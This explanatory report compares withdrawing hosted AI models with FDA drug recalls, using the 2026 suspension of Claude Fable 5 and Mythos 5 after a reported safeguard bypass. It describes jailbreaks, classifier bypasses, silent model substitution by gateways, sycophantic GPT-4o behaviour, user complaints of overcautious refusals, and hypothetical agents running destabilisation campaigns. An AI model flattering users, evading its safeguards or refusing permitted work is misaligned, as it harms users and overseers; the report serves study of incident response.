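# Withdrawing a deployed AI model at short notice: recall, fallback and safe substitution

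## What withdrawing a hosted AI model involves, and how drug recalls are organised

Withdrawing an AI model means removing it from use after people and software have begun to depend on it. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text or computer code in response to written requests. Many are hosted, meaning that the company that made the model keeps its weights (the numbers produced by training) on computers it controls, and customers use the model over the internet. The company can switch off a hosted model for every user within hours. It may do so because it needs the hardware for a successor, because someone has found a danger in the model, or because a government has ordered it to.

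Early withdrawals of deployed AI models caused little disruption. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) observe in *Deployment corrections* that this was too soon for much other software to have come to rely on either. The same paper mentions a 2023 US Senate hearing at which witnesses discussed how to recall dangerous models from the market. The word "recall" comes from ordinary products, and US regulators have used written definitions of it for medicines since the late 1970s. Those definitions only partly fit hosted models, and seeing where they fit requires knowing how a model reaches its users.

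### From the provider to the end user

A program uses a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies. The request contains the model's name, some text and a few settings, and the reply contains the text the model generated. The provider is the company that makes the model and offers it this way; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Customers can also buy access from a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which sells models alongside other computing services, or from a gateway, a firm that offers many providers' models through one API and one bill. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway as a proxy whose customers cannot see which model a request reaches. The application maker builds a product on the model, and the end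 user of that product may not know which model is answering.

Every service in this chain can remove a model on its own schedule, so a report that a model "is gone" means little unless the reader knows which service dropped it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages. UT Dallas' *CometAI Deprecated Model List* shows that the university's in-house AI service for staff and students dropped Claude Opus 4.8 on September 18, 2026, although Anthropic intends to keep that model until at least May 2027. A company can also remove a model from one of its products and keep it in another. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* recounts that OpenAI took GPT-4o out of the ChatGPT app in February 2026 but left it in the API.

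The effect of a withdrawal also depends on the name a customer uses for the model. A pinned version is an identifier that always refers to the same model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at a different one. The two can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version although it carries no date, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Google offers "latest" names and changes the model behind them with each release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI moved its `chat-latest` name to a new snapshot on October 7, 2026. A customer who uses a pinned version knows which model is running but loses service when that model is withdrawn. With a "latest" name, the service probably continues, but with a model the customer did not choose and may not have tested. One model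 can also have several names. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to give a model name on its own API, a deployment name on Microsoft Foundry and an inference profile on Amazon Bedrock, so anyone looking for a withdrawn model in a company's software has to search for more than one name.

Much of the software built on hosted models now calls a model many times for each task. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, describes a system that answers a single question by running a safety check, working out what the user wants, rewriting the query, drafting an answer from retrieved documents, and formatting it. In an agent pipeline, the model also takes a series of actions through tools, such as searching, editing files and sending messages, often with a memory of earlier work and little human review. Each step builds on the previous step's output,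 so changing the model early in the sequence can alter everything after it.

### Why unchanged software behaves differently

Developers can keep running an old copy of an ordinary software library, but they can't keep running a hosted model after its provider shuts it down, because the model is on someone else's machines. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements. In 94% of the cases tied to models already shut down, the developer had to edit source code, which means that the model's name was in the program itself and not in a settings file. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date.

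Two human coders classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs of something broken. Most of the others were planned changes with no mention of breakage. The data also leave out companies' private code and programs whose owners never fixed them, so they cannot give the share of all applications that fail.

When a program requests a retired model, Anthropic's API returns a 404 ("not found") error, and the feature stops. In 8% of the genuine migrations that the coders read, the program failed silently, catching the error and carrying on with an empty result, an apology or a stock answer. One dog-breed identifier returned "Golden Retriever" for every picture. Changing the model name in the program does not always fix the problem, because the replacement may reject settings that the old model accepted. Anthropic's newer models, for instance, return an error when a request sets a non-default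 "temperature", which controls how random the output is.

Even a replacement that accepts every request can change what the software does. *AI Assurance* treats a prompt, the standing instructions that an application sends with each request, as a specification of behaviour, and a different model may respond to it differently, for example by following an instruction more literally or refusing tasks that its predecessor carried out. UT Dallas warns its users that the successors on its list are "not a guaranteed behavioral match". The result may be odd phrasing in an application that answers questions, but an agent pipeline may take different actions.

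### Five events that look alike from outside

When a customer finds that a model has disappeared or started to behave strangely, any of five events may be the cause, and they call for different responses.

A scheduled retirement is a withdrawal that the provider announces in advance, without any finding that the model is hazardous. OpenAI moves a model from "active" to "deprecated", when it still works but has an end date, and then to "shutdown". Anthropic's sequence is much the same but adds a "legacy" stage for models that no longer receive updates. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data).

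An emergency suspension stops a model at once, because of a stated danger or a legal order, and leaves open whether it will return. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced such a suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company disabled for all customers on the day the directive arrived. Ordinary retirement rules allow for such suspensions. OpenAI's minimum notice periods, for example, apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

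In a rollback, the provider sends users back to an earlier version. This works only if that version is still available and free of the fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that a provider unsure whether previous versions share the fault may have to pull them too. Where customers call a model by an alias, the provider can roll back by pointing the alias to the earlier version. Anthropic promises never to change the weights behind an existing identifier, so customers who call its pinned versions would have to switch to the older version's name themselves.

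A correction in place repairs the service while the model keeps running. O'Brien and colleagues list many such measures, including blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, forbidding high-stakes uses and cutting off the model's access to tools. A common one is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that blocks requests or outputs it scores as dangerous. A provider can make such corrections without changing the model's pinned name. Anthropic's guarantee covers the weights, but according to its versioning page, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

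Silent replacement means that another model answers under the old name and nobody tells the customer. Lin and colleagues tested 10 commercial gateways for it by sending problems in mathematics, science, recent events and geography, then comparing the structure and correctness of the replies with those of the genuine models. They did not rely on asking a model what it is, because hidden instructions can dictate the answer. They found substitutions and other faults, such as lost conversation history and wrong bills. The method can show that replies do not match the advertised model, but not why. Replacement of only some requests is harder to detect, and *API-TAIL* (2026) calls it "invisible in any single response". Its statistical audit, which scores a whole batch of replies, had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When one request in ten went to a different model,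 the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The audit is useful to a large customer with time to run it, but of little use to someone who wants to check an answer they received that morning.

### How US drug recalls work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines its recall terms in Title 21, section 7.3, of the Code of Federal Regulations (published online as the eCFR). The table pairs the main ones with their nearest counterparts for a hosted model.

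| Term | Meaning in section 7.3 | Nearest counterpart for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that, in the FDA's view, breaks the law and would justify legal action such as seizure | Withdrawal or correction of a model that its maker or an authority judges unsafe or unlawful to offer |
| Correction | Repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling, destruction or inspection without moving the product elsewhere | A repair that leaves the model in service |
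| Market withdrawal | Removal or correction for a minor violation that would not bring legal action, or for no violation, as in normal stock rotation | Scheduled retirement |
| Stock recovery | Removal or correction of a product that has not reached the market or left the firm's direct control | Pulling a model before its release |
| Consignee | Anyone who received, purchased or used the product | Cloud platforms, gateways, application makers and end users |

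A recall need not remove anything, since a correction also counts as one if the violation is serious enough. A recall differs from a market withdrawal in the reason for it, and the physical act may be identical. An emergency suspension, a rollback or a new safety filter can therefore each be a recall, depending on why the provider did it. Withdrawing a model that customers are already calling is not a stock recovery, even though a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's control, because the regulation also requires that no part of the lot has been released "for sale or use".

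The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes. Class I applies where there is "a reasonable probability" that use of the product, or exposure to it, will cause serious harm to health or death. Class II applies where use may cause harm that is "temporary or medically reversible", or where serious harm is possible but its probability is "remote". Class III applies where use is "not likely to cause adverse health consequences". The definitions don't put numbers on "reasonable" or "remote", so the FDA has to judge severity and likelihood together when it assigns a class.

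Most drug recalls are formally the company's decision; FDA's *Drug Recalls* describes a recall as a voluntary step to remove a defective drug or warn patients about it. FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2022* (2022) also recognises recalls that the agency requests and, under certain statutory powers, recalls that it orders. A recall's depth is how far down the supply chain it reaches, whether to wholesalers, retailers or the people who take the medicine. A wholesaler that passes the notice on to its own customers conducts a sub-recall. If it has relabelled the recalled product or used it as an ingredient, it has made a new product, which may need its own recall. Makers of AI applications are often in this position. They sell a model under their own brand, inside something they built, and their customers would not realise that the model provider's notice applied to them.

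A recall class indicates the "relative degree of health hazard presented by the product being recalled", in the regulation's words. It does not grade the harm of withdrawing the product, which can be greater. Some blood-pressure medicines were recalled because they contained nitrosamines, impurities that may cause cancer. FDA scientists estimated the danger from one of these impurities: if 18,000 people took the highest dose of affected valsartan every day for four years, there might be one additional cancer among them over their lifetimes. Healio's *FDA: What you can tell patients about the ARB recalls* (2019) reports this estimate and the agency's advice to keep taking even the recalled tablets until a pharmacist or doctor supplied a replacement. This advice was compatible with the recall because the FDA weighed the loss of treatment separately from the class. Anyone who uses the three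 classes for AI models also has to assess the harm of withdrawing the model.

### Where a model differs from a pill

The valsartan advice depended on patients having tablets at home, so that they could finish the packet. API users have no such supply. When the provider stops answering, the next request fails, whether it comes from a student or from a hospital's scheduling system. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic harm. This is a forecast and they give no count of cases, but it is fairly clear how a shutdown could cause such harm. The closest equivalent to finishing the packet is dedicated capacity, which OpenAI can sometimes sell to a customer in a planned retirement to keep a model running past its end date. This option is presumably unavailable when the model itself is the hazard or the law forbids offering it.

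The order of events also differs. A drug recall begins with a notice, then people return the product gradually, and some of it never comes back. A provider can withdraw a hosted model everywhere at once, before the notice has reached anyone. Kim found developers who learned of a retirement from the 404 error. This speed is an advantage if the danger is grave, because nobody can keep using the model by oversight. It depends on the provider controlling every copy, so O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to be careful about partners who hold the weights themselves.

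FDA's *Information about Nitrosamine Impurities in Medications* notes that a pharmacist may be able to dispense the same medicine from a batch outside the recall. A model has no unaffected batches, because a fault in its weights is present in every copy of those weights. The customer must therefore move to a different model, and there is nothing like medicine's formal rules on therapeutic equivalence for deciding which models are suitable substitutes.

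All of this assumes that the weights stayed with the provider. Some companies, including Meta and Mistral, publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes their models harder to recall than drugs. Recalled tablets can be returned to the pharmacy, and the rest will eventually run out or expire, but downloaded weights can be kept and used indefinitely. People copy them, fine-tune them into thousands of variants and shrink them to run on a laptop, as Tom's Guide describes, and no single company can turn them off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions it proposes would be "largely unenforceable". The maker can take down its own download page, publish a warning and ask other sites to remove their copies, but anyone who already has the files can choose to keep using them.

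## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer on the evening of June 12, 2026, three days after releasing them. Access returned in stages from June 26. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

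### One model under two names

Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), presented the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safety classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a rival. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

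Before the launch, participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that removes a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. They found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said at the time that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks.

Accounts conflict over whether US officials had agreed to the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had several times notified the government, which did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had received explicit approval. An administration official replied that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had gone ahead anyway.

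### How an order about foreign nationals became a shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but a source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1pm Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not give details of the threat. The models stayed up, and at 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary.

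The letter placed both models under export controls, which governments normally apply to sensitive goods and technology leaving the country. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the central requirement that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because American law recognises a "deemed export". A Harvard Law Review essay explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil may count as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not give a Canadian programmer on a temporary visa in Texas, or its own foreign employees, access to the models without a licence.

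The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company suspended access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking nationality on Anthropic's own accounts would not have been enough, because the end user of an application built on Fable 5 may have no account with Anthropic. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, points out that the company would also have had to show that its customers could keep foreign nationals out.

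The government also seems to have wanted the models offline for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter would force the company to take the models down and phoned Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, a narrower withdrawal would not have satisfied Lutnick, even if Anthropic could have carried one out.

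The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules so long as no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic publicly objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening, so the legal argument did not delay the withdrawal.

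### The evening of June 12

Public records give the times of most of the evening's events to the minute. The monitoring service IsDown kept copies of the notices that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted on their status pages (IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026; IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute until it failed.

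| Time (ET) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00pm | The government tells Anthropic by phone to take both models down within 90 minutes | Axios, from a source at Anthropic |
| 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic posts a notice on its status page | IsDown |
| 9:01pm | Fable 5 still answers in the Claude app and in Claude Code | Willison |
| 9:26pm | AWS posts its own notice | IsDown |
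| 9:59pm | The API returns an error for Fable 5 | Willison |

Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the directive. That timing comes from one user's log, but Axios also puts the loss of access at about 10pm. The status page had posted a notice over an hour earlier, but its headline said Anthropic had already suspended access, while Fable 5 was still answering, and its text was only a link to the company's statement. Anthropic's own incident page has the same headline, and IsDown's copy shows the severity as "Minor".

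In the statement, Anthropic told customers that a government order was forcing it to disable both models for everyone and that its other models would keep working. It apologised, said it believed the order was a misunderstanding, and promised more details within 24 hours. Anthropic used most of the statement to defend Fable 5's safeguards, and did not give a cut-off time, a return date for the models or a recommended replacement.

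Anthropic recommended a replacement in the API's error message: "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." It sent this message with the same 404 code it uses for retired models. A developer who read the log would have known which model to use, but a program that checked only the code could not have distinguished the suspension from an ordinary retirement.

Services that resell Anthropic's models also had to cut off access. AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, and that Opus 4.8 and the other models were unaffected. GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement for Fable 5, saying that it had suspended the model throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, and listing Claude models that customers could still choose. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law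 firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that still pointed to either model. It also told them to check whether any supplier could still send requests to a suspended model, and to record when access ended and which substitute they used.

Some people had just upgraded their subscriptions to use Fable 5. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 if they cancelled by June 20. These terms are uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions noted that they conflicted with Anthropic's standard policy against refunds and told readers to check with the company. Anthropic did not mention refunds in its June 12 statement or in its announcement of the models' return.

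### The return, and what had changed

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work with the government. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem, but that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further fixes.

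Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, without a licence. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government evidently trusted a few known users more than it trusted the safeguards on a model open to everyone.

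The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services. It promised to re-enable access on the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the Japanese consultancy Classmethod reported that on July 1 it got an answer from the model on Bedrock through a route confined to US data centres, but a route meant to work worldwide returned errors. Bedrock listed the model in five regions, up from two on June 10, but one of the original two was missing. A customer who had tied an application to that region would have had to change its settings.

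Fable 5 also returned with a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic, in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported. That figure does not measure how well it resists other techniques. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer the requests it blocked. The company did not say how much more often, so customers could not tell whether the launch figure of under 5% of sessions still held. A programming agent calling Fable 5 by the same name as before might now get more of its answers from Opus 4.8.

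*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some users complained that the model was more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions. The coding complaint fits what Anthropic had announced. The biology complaint is weaker evidence of a change, because Fable 5 had been passing most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 since its launch.

Subscribers also got different terms after the suspension. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost from June 9 to June 22, but subscribers lost ten of those 14 days to the suspension. When the model returned, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until July 7, a deadline Anthropic later extended. After that, they had to pay for it separately.

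### Whether the danger justified the withdrawal

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and one official told Axios that no other company's model had passed the threshold Mythos set. The argument draws some support from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public.

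The government's side also blames Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix the problem before the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have avoided the episode. Anthropic replies that by June 12 it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

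Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside experts took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Other security specialists wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

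These findings are strong evidence about the reported bypass. If an attacker could get the same help from Haiku 4.5, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop them. The findings are weaker evidence about the government's larger worry, that someone might find a broader bypass and reach everything Mythos 5 can do. The government has not published a technical assessment of how likely that was. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the department for its technical evaluation and its criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI has since tested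 both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic eventually corrected the problem with an improved classifier. On the published evidence, it could have done so while Fable 5 stayed in service, with little added danger from the technique that Amazon had found. The case for a full shutdown depends on the risk of a wider bypass, which outsiders cannot yet assess. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity to give companies and governments an agreed basis for such decisions.

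### An easy case for customers

The shutdown showed that a provider can remove a model from its own services and a major cloud platform within five hours of an order. A later withdrawal would have put much more strain on customers. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Forrester judged that most companies had not yet built it into their products in any meaningful way and so were unlikely to suffer substantial harm. This estimate is plausible, though it is an analyst's judgement and not a survey result. Many customers had presumably been using Opus 4.8 the week before, with prompts they had already tested on it.

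Opus 4.8 remained available, but IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on it from 10:03pm ET, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also had errors earlier, on the Monday of that week, so the timing does not prove that customers switching from Fable 5 caused the later ones.

The effect on agents is largely unknown. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as able to work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model, and some agents were probably in the middle of tasks when it became unavailable. Neither Anthropic's posts nor the press coverage includes measurements of what those agents did after Opus 4.8 took over. The nearest published evidence is from the launch announcement, in which Anthropic reported that its automated tests had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deception or helping a user to misuse the model, similar to the level in Opus 4.8.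 However, two models with similar scores on such tests can still act differently when one takes over the other's unfinished work, notes and access to tools.

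## Judging the hazard and choosing how much to withdraw

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was and had no agreed method for settling the question. For medicines, the FDA has a method. Before it classifies a recall, a committee of its scientists evaluates the health hazard using six factors from section 7.41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reprints.

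A provider can ask much the same questions about a hosted model. It first identifies the hazard and grades it. It then looks for the narrowest response that would remove the hazard, and works out how that response would affect the people who depend on the model.

### The six factors, restated for a model

| Factor in section 7.41 | What to find out about a hosted model |
|---|---|
| Disease or injury that has already occurred | What harm have people reported, and do the logs tie it to the model's output? |
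| Existing conditions that could contribute to the hazard | Which tools, permissions or connected software could turn a bad output into a harmful act? |
| Hazard to different groups, especially those at greatest risk | Who uses the model, who else do its actions affect, and which of them could it hurt most? |
| Seriousness | What is the worst credible result, and can anyone undo it? |
| Likelihood | How often does the fault appear, or how hard must an attacker work to exploit it? |
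| Immediate or long-range consequences | Does the harm come at once, build up with use, or surface months later? |

The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* divides each factor into questions for the committee. On past injuries, for example, the committee asks what evidence connects them with the product and whether the patient followed the directions on the label. An AI provider can often answer such questions better than a drug maker can, because it may have a record of every request and reply, unless a customer's contract forbids keeping one. Another question on the FDA's worksheet is whether the user can easily identify the problem. People notice when a model returns nonsense, but they may not notice when it flatters them or writes code with a subtle security hole, in which case they will not protect themselves.

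A model can hurt people who have never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack or someone it falsely accuses of a crime, whereas a medicine mostly endangers the person who takes it. The provider therefore has to include people other than its customers when it assesses who is at risk.

Likelihood is the hardest factor to carry over to AI models. The FDA compares the number of injuries with the total amount of use, such as the number of prescriptions. This works for a model that makes mistakes at a steady rate, but not for deliberate misuse, where one capable attacker can do all the damage and the millions of harmless requests from everyone else don't indicate how great the danger is. The provider instead has to estimate the chance that at least one attacker will succeed before the provider can correct the fault.

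The last factor matters because withdrawing a model stops only new outputs. Vulnerable code that the model wrote last month is still running in customers' products, and anyone who obtained a dangerous recipe still has it. When past outputs can still cause harm, the provider has to deal with them as well as the model.

Section 7.41 also requires the committee to support its conclusion about contributing conditions with scientific documentation, or to state that the conclusion is the evaluators' opinion. A similar rule would have helped in June 2026, when outsiders could not tell how much of the government's case against Fable 5 rested on tests and how much on judgement.

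The FDA's committee normally has two working days to finish its evaluation. It must re-evaluate the hazard promptly when new data arrive, and at least every two weeks if they keep arriving. The worksheet has a box for hazards the committee lacks the data to assess, and the FDA can list a recall publicly as "not yet classified". Two days is a long time for a hosted model that an attacker may be exploiting, so a provider will sometimes have to restrict the model before finishing the evaluation. It should then write down what it does not yet know and when it will review the restriction, because a temporary restriction with no review date can easily become permanent.

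### A three-class scale for models

The following scale is this report's own adaptation of the FDA's classes, and it has no official standing.

| Class | Continued use of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | has a reasonable probability of causing death, serious injury or comparable damage that nobody can undo | A model whose filters no longer stop it from explaining how to make a biological weapon |
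| II | may cause harm that is temporary or repairable, or could cause serious harm with only a remote probability | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| III | breaks the law or the provider's published rules but is unlikely to hurt anyone | A model that omits a label the law requires on its output |

For ordinary faults, the scale uses the likelihood that a given user, or a person affected by that user's work, will be harmed. Using the likelihood that anyone at all will be harmed would put nearly every fault in a very popular model into Class I. The number of people at risk still matters, so a provider should record it next to the class. For misuse, the scale uses the chance of one successful attack, for the reason given above.

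OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is a fairly clear Class II case. The company finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI acknowledged that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

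For most people the harm was slight and reversible. For someone in a mental health crisis it could have been grave, but the probability for any one user was presumably remote, which makes Class II the right grade. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Nobody has published the real rate of serious harm, but if it were, for illustration, one in a million users each week, 500 people a week would have been seriously harmed. A provider should therefore not delay just because a hazard is Class II.

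Late on April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew the new version from everyone, although the hazard was only Class II. This disrupted users very little because they had been using the old version a few days earlier.

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio in late 2025 is harder to grade. Gemma is a family of small models whose weights anyone can download, and AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's models. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented an accusation against her when asked whether she had been accused of rape. Google replied that it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions. It took the model off AI Studio but kept it available to developers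 through the API.

The harm in this case fell on someone who may never have used the model. A false accusation is damaging, but people can usually correct it, so Class II fits better than Class III. Google's response made sense if the danger came from members of the public who took Gemma's answers for facts. It did not reduce the model's tendency to invent facts, which remained in the API and in every downloaded copy, so an application maker could still have shown the public the same false answers.

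Fable 5's grade would depend on which hazard the evaluator assessed. The bypass that Amazon reported gave attackers only what they could already get from weaker models, which suggests Class III or the bottom of Class II. A bypass that gave access to all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities would be Class I if someone was reasonably likely to find it soon, and Class II if the chance was remote.

As the GPT-4o case shows, the class alone does not determine how much to withdraw. In general, the FDA extends Class I recalls to consumers, Class II to retailers and Class III to wholesalers, but it instructs staff in its manual that a recall strategy depends on the circumstances and not necessarily on the class. A provider can withdraw a model completely over a moderate hazard if a good substitute is ready, and may have good reason to keep a more dangerous model partly in service if a narrow restriction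 would contain the danger.

### From limiting some users to a full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five groups. They suggest output filters to block dangerous biological or chemical designs. For harms that grow with volume, such as misinformation, they suggest limiting how often the model can be used. The other entries in the right-hand column below extend the same reasoning.

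| Response | Examples | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking particular accounts; admitting only approved customers | The provider knows who is causing the harm, or whom it can trust |
| Limits on frequency | Capping requests, end users or applications | The harm grows with volume |
| Limits on capabilities | Filtering outputs; stopping fine-tuning; shortening the text the model can take into account; restricting its autonomy | The danger lies in a particular ability |
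| Limits on uses | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting off tools; offering only a narrower version of the model | The fault is dangerous only in some settings |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market; powering it off; destroying it; barring its return until an independent review | Nothing narrower contains the danger |

A provider can combine these. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of letting external auditors continue to fine-tune a model when everyone else loses that right. They also distinguish four degrees of shutdown. The degree matters because a provider can bring back a model it has only removed from the market, but not one it has destroyed.

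Two invented cases in the paper show how to decide how much to withdraw. In the first, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, which makes it practical to run autonomous agents on its model. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and others turn out to be stealing trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. The higher limit had made the harm possible, so removing it is enough, and the model stays in service.

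In the second case, attackers defeat the filters on a developer's model using prompts generated by another company's leaked model. The developer cannot patch the vulnerabilities fast enough, and its model produces, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access for approved customers and security testers, but decides that attackers could break into those accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

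The difference between the two cases suggests that a provider considering any narrow restriction needs to know whether it can identify the users or requests it wants to block, whether a determined attacker could get round the block, and whether it can put the block in place before serious harm occurs. The June 2026 order failed the first test because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

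These decisions are much easier if the company has prepared for them. O'Brien and colleagues describe four stages of incident response, which they adapted from computer security.

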